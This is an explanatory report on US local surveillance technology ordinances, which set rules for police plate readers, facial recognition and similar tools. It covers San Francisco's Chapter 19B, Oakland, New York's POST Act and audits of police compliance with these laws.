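# Local surveillance technology ordinances and what they show about enforceable oversight of AI

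## What are surveillance technology ordinances, and how do they work?

A surveillance technology ordinance is a city or county law that requires approval or reporting for the local government's own surveillance tools, or bans them. Typically, a police department that wants a network of plate-reading cameras must publicly describe the system, propose rules for it and get the elected council's approval before signing a contract. It must later report on how officers used the cameras. US cities and counties have passed such laws since 2013. Several of the tools they cover are AI systems, so these laws are among the oldest binding rules on how American governments use AI.

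The laws address a weakness in how cities oversee police purchases. Council members control a police department mostly through its budget, so they have little control over equipment the budget doesn't pay for. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), recalled in 2021 that about five years earlier, federal grant money for surveillance equipment kept growing, and police in almost every jurisdiction could acquire tools on their own authority and in secret. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, by the civil liberties group Restore the Fourth, lists other ways police can get equipment without going through the council. The Department of Defense passes on military equipment for the cost of shipping, private police foundations buy equipment and lend it, and some wealthy donors give it.

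Small contracts may also go unreviewed by elected officials. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, the city manager and purchasing agent could approve contracts of up to $100,000 without showing them to the elected commission. Commissioners did not change this for certain surveillance contracts until September 2026, according to Public Media Network's *Kalamazoo City Commission Adopts New Public Review Requirement for Surveillance Technology* (2026).

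### The tools

Six kinds of tool come up most often in the laws and in the disputes over them.

- A licence plate reader is a camera system whose software reads the number plates of passing cars and stores each one, with time and place, in a searchable database.
- Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of faces in order to identify the person.
- A cell-site simulator imitates a mobile phone mast, so that phones nearby connect to it and give away their identity and location.
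- A gunshot detector is a set of microphones around a neighbourhood, with software that picks out sounds like gunfire and works out where they came from.
- A drone is a small aircraft without a crew, which police usually fly with a camera on board.
- Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it.

Facial recognition relies on machine learning, which means developers train the software on large collections of face images instead of writing its rules by hand. Current plate readers generally use trained models to find and read the plate, and gunshot detectors use them to distinguish gunfire from fireworks, often with a person checking the result. Predictive policing products vary, and some use older statistical methods. A cell-site simulator is radio equipment and needs no AI. Whether drone surveillance involves AI depends on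 the software that analyses the video.

The older ordinances define surveillance by the information a tool gathers about people, so a trained model goes through the same review as a plain camera.

### From Seattle to 26 jurisdictions

Seattle passed the first surveillance technology ordinance in 2013, requiring the council's approval before departments bought surveillance equipment. Activists had learned the year before that the police had acquired two drones, a network of 30 cameras along the waterfront and a downtown wireless network capable of tracking phones, all without public notice. The law professor Vincent Southerland writes in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* that months after the law took effect, an activist found that the police had sent the council nothing to review. He adds that in 2016 reporters revealed that the department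 had secretly bought Geofeedia, a program for monitoring social media posts and locating the people who wrote them. The council passed a broader law in July 2017.

In 2013 residents of Oakland, California, discovered that the city was building a $10.9 million centre to link more than 700 cameras with plate readers, gunshot detectors and other equipment. After months of protest, the council limited the project to the port and airport and set up a citizens' committee to write its privacy policy. That committee led to a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission, which had the job of drafting a general surveillance ordinance. The ordinance passed in 2018.

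By then the standard form of the law existed. Santa Clara County, which includes most of Silicon Valley, passed it in June 2016, and Southerland counts the county as the first jurisdiction with such an ordinance. The ACLU built on the county's text, and in September 2016 it joined 16 other national organisations in launching Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a campaign with a model bill that any city could adapt. The partners included the NAACP and the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for limits on federal power. The ACLU's launch announcement, *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*, gives the number of cities with planned bills as 11 but lists 12.

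The best current count is 26 jurisdictions with nearly 18 million residents, from the ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy*, a campaign page dated 4 November 2026. Older counts differ because they used different criteria. In early 2021, *New CCOPS On The Beat*, from the New York privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, counted 15 jurisdictions with CCOPS laws and at least 25 with any limit on police surveillance or oversight of it. Marlow counted 21 CCOPS laws that same year. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, listed 19 jurisdictions, including New Orleans and Nashville, whose laws arose independently of the CCOPS campaign.

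Nearly half of the 18 million people in the ACLU's figure live in New York City, where the council cannot refuse the police a surveillance tool. The spread of these laws has also slowed considerably, by the ACLU's own count. In 2021, Marlow celebrated a pace of one new law every 2.67 months, but the campaign has added only about five in the five years since.

Several cities outside the official tally adopted or advanced surveillance rules in 2026. In August, the council of Urbana, Illinois, required its own approval for new police technology and databases (WAND-TV, *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*). Leh (2026) reported in October, in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*, that the council of Pflugerville, Texas, had passed an act on AI, surveillance tools and data sharing just after the city cancelled a contract with the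 camera company Flock. In November, Anchorage adopted reporting and oversight rules that cover drones and plate readers and explicitly name AI programs (Hughes, 2026, *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*). Later that month, the council of Alexandria, Virginia, moved ahead with its own rules (Yurrita, 2026, *Alexandria leaders moves forward with new rules for oversight of police surveillance technology*).

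### The model bill and three kinds of law

The CCOPS model bill, which Southerland goes through section by section, gives the elected council the final say over each tool. A department that wants a tool must publish an impact report covering how the tool works, how the department plans to use it and how it may affect residents' rights. The report must come with a use policy that sets binding rules on permitted uses and on who may see, keep and share the data. The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that the tool will not discriminate or burden one group more than others.

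After the council approves a tool, the model requires the department to report each year on how and where it used the tool, what it cost and what complaints it received, and the public gets a hearing. If the council no longer finds that the tool meets the standard, it can end the use or rewrite the policy. The campaign's principles reject "grandfathering", so tools that the police already own go through the same process. If the council has not approved one of these within 180 days of receiving the paperwork, the department must stop using it.

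The bill's toughest provisions are those on enforcement. It creates a private right of action, which lets individuals sue to enforce the law themselves. A court could order the city to comply and could suppress evidence, which keeps prosecutors from using what the police gathered unlawfully. Violating the law would be a crime. The city would have to delete data gathered in breach of the law, after giving a defendant anything that helped the defence. An advisory committee, with seats for people from heavily surveilled groups, would assess each year whether the city's tools were hurting some communities more than others. Southerland notes that the bill defines other terms but not "community" or "control".

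Few cities took the whole package. What they passed falls into three types, and some cities combine them.

Approval laws, which follow the model's central idea, bar departments from acquiring or using a covered tool until the council votes for it. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and San Diego have such laws, as do most of the places on the NACDL's list.

Reporting laws require only disclosure. New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish impact reports and use policies and to take public comments. The city's inspector general for the police must audit them every year. The act doesn't give the city council a vote on surveillance tools, which Restore the Fourth attributes to the City Charter, under which the council has no authority to deny the police a tool. The law firm Hogan Lovells, which worked with S.T.O.P. on its assessment,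 called New York a significant outlier with the weakest law of the group.

Some ordinances ban a technology outright. San Francisco's 2019 approval law included a ban on facial recognition, which the ACLU calls the first municipal ban in the country. New Orleans passed bans without an approval system. The council doesn't have to review a banned technology every year, but someone still has to notice when an officer violates the ban.

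| City | Must the council approve tools? | Who advises before the vote | Bans on the NACDL's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Yes | Committee on Information Technology | Facial recognition |
| Oakland | Yes | Privacy Advisory Commission | Facial recognition |
| Berkeley | Yes | Police Review Commission | Facial recognition |
| San Diego | Yes | Privacy Advisory Board | None |
| New York | No | Public comment only | None |
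| New Orleans | No | No body | Facial recognition, predictive policing, cell-site simulators, characteristics tracking |

### San Francisco's Chapter 19B, step by step

San Francisco is both a city and a county, and its council is an elected, 11-member Board of Supervisors. The board's *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) added Chapter 19B to the Administrative Code in June 2019, and its *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) revised the chapter in December 2024.

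The ordinance defines surveillance technology as any software or electronic device used or designed to collect, keep, process or share information "capable of being associated with" any individual or group. The information can be sound, images, location, body heat, biometric data or smells. The supervisors listed examples, including plate readers, cell-site simulators, body cameras, gunshot detectors, software that forecasts crime and tools for breaking into computers. They also listed exemptions, 17 in all after the 2024 revision, including ordinary office equipment, parking ticket devices and police dispatch systems. The definition is broad enough that a device for counting visitors at a park gate goes through the same process as a camera drone.

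A department needs an approved use policy before it applies for a grant, accepts a gift or borrows a device, even if no money changes hands. It also needs one before it uses an existing tool for a new purpose or in a new place, or agrees to receive surveillance data regularly from an outside organisation. These requirements closely follow the ways police had bypassed councils. San Francisco's general rule required the Board's approval only for grants of $100,000 or more, and the 2019 ordinance removed that threshold for surveillance tools.

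The department then writes its impact report. In it, the department must explain the technology, list where it may be used and give crime figures for those places, assess the effect on civil liberties, set out costs and funding, disclose whether an outside company will hold the data, and summarise other governments' experience with it, including failures and abuses. The use policy is more detailed. Among other things, it must set out the authorised and forbidden uses, which job titles have access, how long data may be kept and why, which agencies may receive data and under what legal standard, what training officers need, and the penalties for breaking the policy.

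Until 2024, the Committee on Information Technology (COIT), a city advisory body, drafted that policy. Now the department that wants the tool drafts it. COIT still considers a new policy at a public hearing and recommends that the Board adopt, change or reject it, but amendments to an existing policy go straight to the Board.

The department must post both documents on its website at least 30 days before the Board's first public meeting on the policy. The Board approves the use policy by ordinance, which makes it law. The ordinance needs two votes of the full Board and then goes to the mayor, who can veto it. The process can be slow. San Francisco Public Works' *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2026), which covers that department's drones, lists a COIT review in July 2020 but no Board review until August 2021. It lists another Board review in May 2026.

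San Francisco's supervisors copied the model bill's approval test almost word for word. The benefits must outweigh the costs, civil liberties must be protected, and there must be no discriminatory use or unequal impact. But they softened the requirement. Under the model bill, a council "shall only approve" a technology if it makes those findings, while San Francisco's ordinance describes them as the Board's policy. The chapter has no guidance on how to weigh a benefit such as recovering a car against keeping a month of strangers' movements in a database. In practice, supervisors have to state a conclusion in public, but the judgement is theirs.

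A department must deliver its first annual report within 12 months of approval. The 2019 law then required one every year for each tool. Since the 2024 revision, a department files a single report on all its tools every two years, which keeps the name "annual report". Departments must still describe how they used a tool, whether it worked, what complaints they received and any breaches of the policy, but they no longer have to report which outside bodies received the data or what the tool cost to run.

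A department may use an unapproved tool in exigent circumstances, meaning emergencies in which someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must stop when the emergency ends or after seven days, whichever comes first, and report to the Board within 60 days. It must also discard any data not needed for an investigation, unless a court or another law requires it to keep them.

San Francisco departs furthest from the model ordinance in its treatment of older tools. A draft of the 2019 ordinance had the model's rule, under which a department would have to stop using an existing tool if the Board had not approved a policy for it within 180 days of submission. The supervisors removed that rule before passage, and the final text lets departments keep using older tools until the Board acts, however long that takes. Departments at first had 180 days to propose policies for these tools,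 but the 2024 revision replaced the deadline with a public report on the backlog every six months. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) reports that the backlog still stood at 31 tools in October 2025.

Anyone may sue the city over a violation and recover legal costs if they win. They must first give written notice, and the city then has 30 days, known as a cure period, to correct the violation. The supervisors deleted a draft clause that would have made knowing misuse a misdemeanour, and the remedies do not include suppression of evidence.

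### Where Oakland, Berkeley and San Diego differ

The four California cities all require an impact report, a use policy and a council vote. They differ most in who examines a proposal before the vote.

Oakland sends each proposal to its Privacy Advisory Commission, which reviews it and makes a recommendation to the council. Berkeley gave this task to its existing Police Review Commission. San Diego created a Privacy Advisory Board and added community meetings where residents can comment. None of the three bodies can bind its city council.

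Southerland groups San Francisco with Oakland, Berkeley and Seattle as cities whose laws rely on an independent community body. That seems too generous to San Francisco. COIT set up a Privacy and Surveillance Advisory Board to examine proposals, but the San Francisco Controller's Office lists the board's members as employees of six city offices, including its own. They may well be expert and careful, but they are colleagues of the people making the request, unlike a resident who joined a commission after fighting a surveillance centre.

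Cities also differ in what happens after approval. San Francisco's Board receives the periodic report with a resolution to accept it, but does not then vote on the tool's future. In Oakland, after the commission's annual review of the report, the council must revisit its original finding that benefits outweigh costs. If it sets that finding aside, use must stop. San Diego's council also votes each year on whether approved tools may stay in use. Berkeley's chapter, *Acquisition and Use of Surveillance Technology*, has a section on oversight after approval. It also has sections on public access to surveillance contracts and on whistleblower protection, which San Francisco's 2019 ordinance lacked.

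San Diego also has a stricter test at the start. Under 2024 amendments, its City Council must consider whether an effective alternative exists that would cost less and intrude less on civil rights. San Francisco's test doesn't require this comparison, so a tool can pass there if it is better than having no tool.

### Who is outside the law

A city can regulate only the officials that state law allows it to. A higher government's law can displace a lower one's, which is called preemption. California's constitution requires counties to have a district attorney, who prosecutes crimes, and a sheriff, who in San Francisco mainly runs the jails. State law bars local legislation that would interfere with their power to investigate and prosecute.

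Chapter 19B addresses this by having the district attorney or sheriff send a letter to the Controller, the city's chief financial officer and auditor, certifying that an investigation or prosecution needs a particular tool. The office must also explain how following the chapter would obstruct that work, or declare that the explanation itself would obstruct it. The letter must identify the tool and is a public record. The Board may hold a hearing and ask the official to attend, but the chapter gives the Board no power to reject the certification.

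The San Francisco Controller's Office found that the district attorney had exempted 26 technologies in this way and the sheriff 22. Both offices argued in their letters that the required disclosures would show criminals how to avoid detection. Their combined 48 exemptions nearly equal the 53 use policies that the whole city had adopted by August 2024. Both offices' exempt tools include facial recognition software, which the same ordinance bans every ordinary department from using. Whether a tool is exempt has little to do with its risk. For example, the sheriff's GPS trackers are exempt, while the police and probation departments need a policy for theirs.

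State law forbids obstruction, which explains why some exemption exists. It does not fully explain this one, because the supervisors let the two officials decide what counts as obstruction. The Controller's Office suggested instead that their offices still write use policies and monitoring reports, and that the city keep the sensitive parts confidential.

San Francisco's police are now partly exempt from Chapter 19B, the city's surveillance technology ordinance. For example, the chapter has not covered street cameras approved by the police chief since voters passed Proposition E in March 2024, according to the text in the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*.

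### A request for plate readers

Suppose a police department has no license plate readers and wants fifty, and a state grant would cover the price. Under the original Chapter 19B, the request would proceed as follows.

The police department itself can be the first to reject the cameras. It cannot apply for the grant until it has an approved policy, so the chief has to decide at the outset whether the cameras are worth a public argument. Marlow reports that police have dropped tools at this stage because they expected the review to go badly. If the chief goes ahead, staff write the impact report, covering the proposed locations, the crime figures for those streets, the running costs and the name of any company that will store the records.

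COIT drafts the use policy and holds its hearing. It might shorten the period for keeping plate records or recommend against the scheme. A negative recommendation would be awkward for the police, but the Board can still approve the policy. The City Attorney reviews the draft and can delay it over legal defects. The documents then go online for at least 30 days. Residents can write, organise and attend, but they can't vote on the policy.

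The Board of Supervisors makes the main decision. A committee hears the item first and makes a recommendation, and then the full Board votes twice. Six of the 11 supervisors can block the license plate readers. They can also approve them with limits, for instance by allowing their use to find stolen cars and missing people but forbidding searches on behalf of other agencies. The mayor can veto the Board's decision, and the Board can override the veto.

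The Board must also authorise the department to accept the grant, whatever its size, and the department must attach the approved policy to its request. San Francisco's purchasing office, OCA, then checks for the policy too. Its manual for other departments, the *OCA Technology Purchasing Guidebook*, requires a policy before anyone signs the contract. A buyer who finds none can refuse to proceed, so procurement clerks are among the few people in the process who can, in practice, block a purchase.

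The first annual report comes within a year of approval. It should show how often officers searched the database, whether the searches helped solve crimes, and what complaints came in. In Oakland, the council must then decide again whether the benefits justify the costs, which gives it another chance to end the programme. In San Francisco, the supervisors can accept the report and do nothing, and the cameras stay up. To remove them, the Board would have to pass a new ordinance.

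Proposition E has since reversed the order for San Francisco's police. The same department could now install the fifty readers first, take up to a year to propose a policy, and keep using them after that unless the Board passes an ordinance rejecting the policy.

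## Do police departments comply?

Police departments comply in part. Auditors in San Francisco and New York found that departments complete much of the paperwork these laws require. But the paperwork is often years late for tools the departments already owned, and it can contain so little detail that a council member would learn almost nothing from it. It is harder to tell whether officers then follow the rules, because few auditors have had the records to check.

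An auditor can spot a late document from its date and a thin one by reading it. Missing documents are harder to catch, because the auditor first has to learn that the tool exists, and often only the department that owns it knows.

### Missing policies in San Francisco

The San Francisco Controller's Office tested two samples in its October 2025 audit. To check the approval process, the auditors examined one technology from each of 11 departments, out of the 22 that had an approved use policy. To check annual reports, they read the reports due in 2022 and 2023 for one technology from each of 12 departments whose policies the Board of Supervisors had approved in 2021.

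Both were convenience samples. The auditors picked cases that were practical to examine instead of drawing them at random, so the results can't be generalized to the whole city. The selection probably also makes San Francisco's compliance look better than it is, because both samples excluded tools still waiting for an approved policy, and the second came from departments that had policies approved in 2021, the first year in which the Board adopted any.

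The auditors counted those tools separately, using the city's inventories. Departments had until 27 December 2019 to propose policies for the tools they already used. Of the 31 tools that still had no approved policy almost six years later, 22 belonged to the police. The police had policies for their plate readers, street cameras and gunshot detectors, but not for their GPS trackers or the reconnaissance robots they use in special operations.

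Comparing these 31 tools with the 53 policies the city had adopted by August 2024 would not give a compliance rate. The two counts come from different dates, some of the 53 policies may cover tools bought after 2019, and neither count includes the tools that the sheriff and the district attorney exempted.

COIT, the city's technology committee, blamed the delay on the number of policies, the time needed for legal review, uneven capacity across departments and the pandemic. It had also received no extra money for the work and had assigned one full-time employee to it. COIT gave departments one 90-day extension, then stopped granting formal extensions so its staff could concentrate on getting policies to the Board.

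These are believable reasons for missing a deadline in 2019 and 2020, but they are less convincing for 2025. The pandemic disrupted every department, so it can't explain why the police have most of the backlog, although they may have owned more tools to begin with. The final ordinance also had no cut-off for older tools, so the police could miss the deadline and keep using them. The main pressure came from the privacy group Secure Justice, which sent the police a formal notice in 2023 and went to court in 2024.

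Compliance was better for tools that did reach the Board. Most of the 11 sampled departments skipped some step that the ordinance prescribed, but the auditors considered this mostly harmless, because the steps duplicated the ordinary process for passing a city law. For example, the Board posts draft ordinances on its own website and waits at least 30 days before voting. But elsewhere in the audit, they criticise departments for posting documents late or not at all, which they say deprived people of the chance to comment before a policy became law. The milder judgement seems right for residents who follow the Board's agenda, but those who checked only the department's website, where the ordinance required the documents to be posted, could have missed the chance to comment.

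### Emergencies that nobody else records

The auditors found six reports in which San Francisco's police told the Board that they had used an unapproved tool in an emergency. Four met the 60-day deadline, one was eight days late and one was 45 days late. The police said that the first late report was their first ever, and that staff had taken extra time to follow the process correctly. In the other case, they said, staff had been unsure whether the ordinance covered the incident.

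The auditors accepted both explanations as reasonable, but the second is more worrying than a 45-day delay. If staff don't know whether an incident counts, they may sometimes decide that it doesn't and file no report, and a check for late reports would miss the incident.

San Francisco keeps no central record of urgent uses, so the auditors could check only what departments had posted on their websites. Only the police had posted anything, and the auditors did not determine whether other departments had used unapproved tools in emergencies. The on-time rate of four out of six therefore covers only emergencies that the police disclosed, and doesn't measure how many went undisclosed.

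Complaints have the same weakness, because a department investigates complaints about its own violations and describes the outcome in its own annual report. If the department leaves a complaint out, the Board, COIT and the public have no other way to learn of it.

Part of the problem was that the ordinance put nobody in charge of monitoring compliance. COIT guided departments through the approval process, but it had no authority to check on urgent use, complaints or whether documents were posted online. In September 2025, just before the audit came out, the City Administrator designated COIT as the body that may issue standards and guidelines. The City Administrator's office also promised to decide by 1 June 2026 whether COIT had enough resources, and to have its staff publish rules or guidelines by 1 July and tell departments by 30 September what an adequate annual report should show. None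 of these commitments lets COIT penalize a department that ignores the guidance.

### Reports with nothing in them

San Francisco's annual reports did best on timing, with all 12 in the sample arriving by the deadline, but some had hardly any content. The Fire Department reported only that its drone "technology has been used according to policy" and did not describe any flights or their purposes. The homelessness department wrote that its security camera had been effective in keeping shelter clients safe, but gave no data to support this.

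Both reports were submitted on time, but neither would help the Board judge whether a tool's benefits still outweigh its costs, which is what the reports are for.

The auditors compared San Francisco's reporting on gunshot detectors with that of San Jose, a nearby city that reviews its tools under a different system. San Jose's report for 2023 sorted the alerts by what they turned out to be, so readers could see how often they were right.

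| Period in 2023 | True | False | Duplicate | Unknown | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February to 7 July | 61 | 42 | 6 | 20 | 129 |
| 8 July to 31 December | 111 | 9 | 4 | 17 | 141 |
| Whole period | 172 | 51 | 10 | 37 | 270 |

About 64% of the alerts were for real gunfire and 19% were false. If all 37 unknown alerts were also false, the false share would be about a third. False alerts fell sharply during the year, from 42 out of 129 to nine out of 141. The audit doesn't explain the improvement, but a council member who saw these figures would know to ask about it.

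Even this table has no figure for gunshots that the system missed, so it measures only how reliable an alert is once it arrives. It also can't show whether the alerts helped police reach victims sooner or arrest anyone. Still, it is far more useful than the most recent equivalent from San Francisco's police, who gave only the number of alerts. That number would rise if there were more shootings, but also if the software mistook more fireworks for gunshots.

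San Jose's reports also differ in that the police were not the only ones checking their compliance. The city's Digital Privacy Office stated that it had reviewed access logs, accuracy figures and programme summaries for the gunshot detectors and plate readers to verify that the police had followed the rules. The check was not fully independent, because the office is part of the same city government.

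### New York's policies were too vague to audit

Documents that lack detail weaken oversight more in New York, where it depends on what the police disclose rather than on a council vote. The POST Act combines the impact report and the use policy into a single "impact and use policy". The inspector general for the police, in the city's Department of Investigation, is supposed to audit each year whether officers follow these policies.

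The Department of Investigation could not carry out the first audit required by the POST Act, even though it concluded that the NYPD had largely complied with the act. Its report, *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), reviewed the 36 policies that the NYPD had posted in April 2021. The NYPD had written something under every heading, but most of it was too general for an investigator to test an officer's conduct against.

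According to the report, the section on rules for using the technology was essentially identical in 83% of the policies. In 33 of the 36 policies, the police wrote that the tool had no known health and safety issues, but they told investigators they had done no new research on this. They also wrote in every policy that other government agencies could get limited access to police systems, but they never named an agency. The plate-reader policy gave a retention period of five years and then listed other periods for 15 types of offence, without explaining which applied when.

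The section on discrimination contained the least information. The act, as passed in 2020, required the police to disclose any "disparate impacts" on legally protected groups, meaning effects that fall more heavily on one group than on others. But it referred to the impact of the policy, which the police took to mean the document rather than the technology. The law already forbids the police to write a discriminatory policy, so this reading left them almost nothing to disclose. Only five of the 36 policies discussed whether the tool might affect some groups more than others. All 36 included a promise of safeguards against "impartial and biased law enforcement", an obvious mistake which suggests that nobody read the sentence closely before copying it.

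Investigators also objected to the police grouping several tools under one policy. Digidog, a remote-controlled robot dog with cameras and microphones, came under the policy for "situational awareness cameras", so the public could not learn from it how the robot moves or what safety risks it might pose. The police replied that the tools in each group worked in similar ways, that the act did not require an inventory of every device, and that grouping had helped them meet a 180-day deadline. They added that grouping the tools would leave officers with fewer repetitive policies to memorise.

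That last point is reasonable, and the inspector general later accepted some grouping. But the act requires 90 days' public notice before the police use a new technology, and they could start using a new device at once by placing it under an old heading.

Investigators found a more basic problem with the software that police use to search social media. The department kept no history of officers' searches and didn't know whether the vendor did, so even a perfectly written policy would have been impossible to audit. The department also could not produce the vendor's terms of use, because it had bought the software through another city agency.

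### The police did what the law spelled out

The inspector general's second report, published in May 2024, covered five technologies that the police had introduced in 2023. The police had written no new policies for them but had amended existing policies to cover four: a security robot, a GPS tracking system, a fingerprint app and an augmented reality app. The inspector general agreed that these four could share policies with older tools but found that the amendments left out required information. Digidog still had no policy of its own, and the inspector general criticized the police for grouping tools in an "overly expansive manner" (quoted in City & State, 2024).

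The police accepted five of the report's seven recommendations. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Recommendations from DOI's 2023 report on NYPD surveillance technologies* (2025), they rejected the other two, which the act did not explicitly require. One was to include ways to track and monitor how officers use each tool, and the other was to identify each tool's potential impact on protected groups.

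The New York City Department of Investigation released the third report, on drones, in December 2024. amNewYork reported that the published policy omitted mapping technology and a device for smashing glass, and that the police had expanded their drone flights without following their own rules on supervision. This time the police accepted all ten recommendations.

Michael Gerber defended the NYPD's record when he testified for the department in February 2025, pointing out that it had published 37 policies and amended them 16 times since 2020 (citymeetings.nyc, *NYPD's compliance efforts with the POST Act*, 2025). Some amendments reflected new uses of a technology and others corrected errors. The department was therefore maintaining the documents, and the dispute was over how much it had to put in them.

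The council settled much of that dispute by rewriting the act. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025) passed in April 2025 and became law in May without the mayor's signature. It requires a new policy for any new technology that differs in function from existing ones, and gives cameras on drones and cameras on autonomous robots as examples of separate technologies. The police must identify manufacturers and products, unless doing so would endanger people or an active investigation, and must name the outside bodies that have access to the data. The police must also address the possible discriminatory effects of the technology as well as the policy. Existing policies had to meet the new standard within 270 days.

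Two companion laws from the New York City Council addressed the audits. *Local Law No. 54* requires the police to give investigators, on request, an itemised list of their surveillance tools and each tool's functions. *Local Law No. 55* requires a written policy on facial recognition and regular audits of compliance with it.

The police updated all their policies by 4 February 2026, close to the deadline. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), the inspector general's annual review of past recommendations, shows the effect. Before the update, the police had rejected 11 of the 15 recommendations in the 2022 report. Afterwards, only three remained rejected, while six were fully in place and three partly in place. Digidog, which had lacked a suitable policy, is now covered by one for tactical robots.

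The inspector general asked for these changes for more than two years, and the police mostly refused. Once the council made many of them law, the police rewrote everything in about nine months. They seem to have treated the act's text as the limit of their duty, which is a good reason to write such laws in detail. But they probably won't meet any duty the council forgets to spell out.

The police still reject three of the inspector general's recommendations. Under two of them, the department would show the inspector general the rules on data access and retention in its vendor contracts, including new contracts as it signs them. The third would create a working group with council members and community organisations to suggest improvements to the policies.

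### Who checks what officers do?

When the inspector general counts a recommendation as "implemented", that often means a policy now includes the recommended language. Officers may not follow the policy. To check whether they do, someone outside the unit that uses the tool has to examine records of its use, so the department has to keep those records.

Oakland police failed to produce required plate-reader audits and annual reports between 2019 and 2021. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission complained that it could not see the underlying data either. The police write the annual report, so when they don't deliver it, the commission has nothing to review and the council has no basis for its yearly decision on the tool.

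Seattle relies less on the departments' own accounts. Its City Auditor and its inspector general for public safety review how departments use approved technologies, and some of their reviews have found compliance. These findings are stronger evidence than a police department's report on itself because the reviewers had no stake in the result, but they still depend on the logs that the department keeps.

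In a report on facial recognition released on 17 November 2026, New York's inspector general again found that the police largely comply with the POST Act, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The inspector general also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

The only detailed figures are second-hand. They come from *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, and the post cites the local news site Patch. According to the post, the police department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition searches in 2025, and supervisors did not review around a third of them. Investigators also reportedly broke department policy by searching with photos of well-known people in place of photos of a suspect. These figures need to be checked against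 the report itself. If they are right, the department was breaking its own rules, and no one could have found this out by reading its published policy.

The Chief describes the case of Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 after a facial recognition search, although he is eight inches taller than the man he says they were looking for. They held him for two days on a charge of indecent exposure, and the case was later dismissed. The department had published its facial recognition policy four years earlier.

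Auditors fall behind schedule too. New York's act requires a yearly audit, but the inspector general had published only three POST Act reports by the end of 2024 and published none in 2025. Jocelyn Strauber, then head of the Department of Investigation, testified that auditing all the police's surveillance tools every year was not feasible, so each report focuses on a few that concern the public most (citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits* (2025)). This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves most tools unexamined in any given year.

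San Francisco has a similar gap. The San Francisco Administrative Code has required the Controller to audit the use of surveillance technology annually since the 2019–20 fiscal year. The audit of October 2025 came more than four years after an earlier one, which appeared in August 2021 with the press release *San Francisco Needs To Improve The Way It Oversees Its Procurement* (2021). The Board of Supervisors has since considered a bill that would require the audit only once every five years, as the San Francisco Public Press reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*. Lee Hepner, a lawyer who helped write the original ordinance, objected that surveillance technology changes too fast for that.

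## What happens when a department breaks the rules?

Usually very little happens unless somebody sues. Surveillance ordinances offer remedies that range from disciplining an officer to a council vote to stop using a tool. But in the best-documented disputes, city officials left enforcement to a few private groups. Those groups have won one settlement, which they say the city violated from the first day, and have lost one case outright.

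### Who can sue, and what a winner gets

Many cities left out the private right of action that the model bill proposed. According to the NACDL list of 19 jurisdictions, seven grant a full right to sue, including San Francisco, Oakland and San Diego, and three grant a limited one, including Seattle. The other nine, including New York and Berkeley, grant none.

Without that right, a resident has to find some other law to sue under, which can be hard. In October 2026 a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network of more than 500 plate readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the ACLU of Northern California had argued that police need a warrant to search the records, as Nishar and Crocker (2026) explain in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*. The judge followed an earlier appeal ruling that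 drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets, Menconi (2026) reported in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*. The groups have appealed, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026).

A plaintiff suing under an ordinance has to prove only that the department skipped a required step or broke its own policy, not that plate readers violate anyone's constitutional rights.

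In San Francisco, any person "affected" by a violation can sue the city. A court can order a department to stop doing something, declare that it broke the law, or issue a writ of mandate, which orders it to carry out a legal duty. Under the enforcement clause in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), a winning plaintiff gets a court order and legal costs, but no damages.

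In December 2024, three San Diego residents sued over surveillance tools that they said the city had used at Comic-Con and other big events without the required approval (KPBS, *Lawsuit alleges San Diego's use of surveillance tech violates trust ordinance*, 2024). The plaintiffs, Irani, Hall and Wahlstrom, sought money as well as court orders (*Verified Complaint for Damages and Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*).

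In San Francisco, police can keep using the equipment during a lawsuit unless the plaintiff persuades a judge to stop them. The enforcement clause has no automatic halt when a suit is filed.

Since an amendment in December 2019, nobody can sue over a violation that the department corrects within the city's 30-day cure period. This works well when someone forgot to post a document, but badly when an officer has already run a search, because the department can't undo the search and the clause doesn't explain what would count as correcting it. The city must at least post a notice describing any correction, so a complaint can make a violation public without a trial.

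### Oakland's settlement and the second suit

Oakland's best-known plaintiff, Brian Hofer, chaired the city's own Privacy Advisory Commission. He sued in September 2021, both as an individual and as director of the nonprofit Secure Justice, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model, some question whether Oakland's privacy commission is* (2021). Since March 2019, he had been asking for records of who searched the police's plate-reader database. The police told him he would have to file a public records request, despite his position.

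Besides the missing audits, Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) reports that the police admitted keeping license plate records for two years, although their policy required them to delete the data after six months. The police also confirmed that they had given the FBI access without following the policy's procedure for data requests.

The police had cited 147 emails about searches of past data to justify keeping old records, but they refused to show the emails to the commission. In July 2021, after Hofer threatened to sue, they released some of them. Secure Justice found that most of the searches began within 48 hours of an incident, and that only one email showed the data helping an investigation. This was a plaintiff's interpretation of an incomplete set of emails, but the commission had received less evidence in two years of asking.

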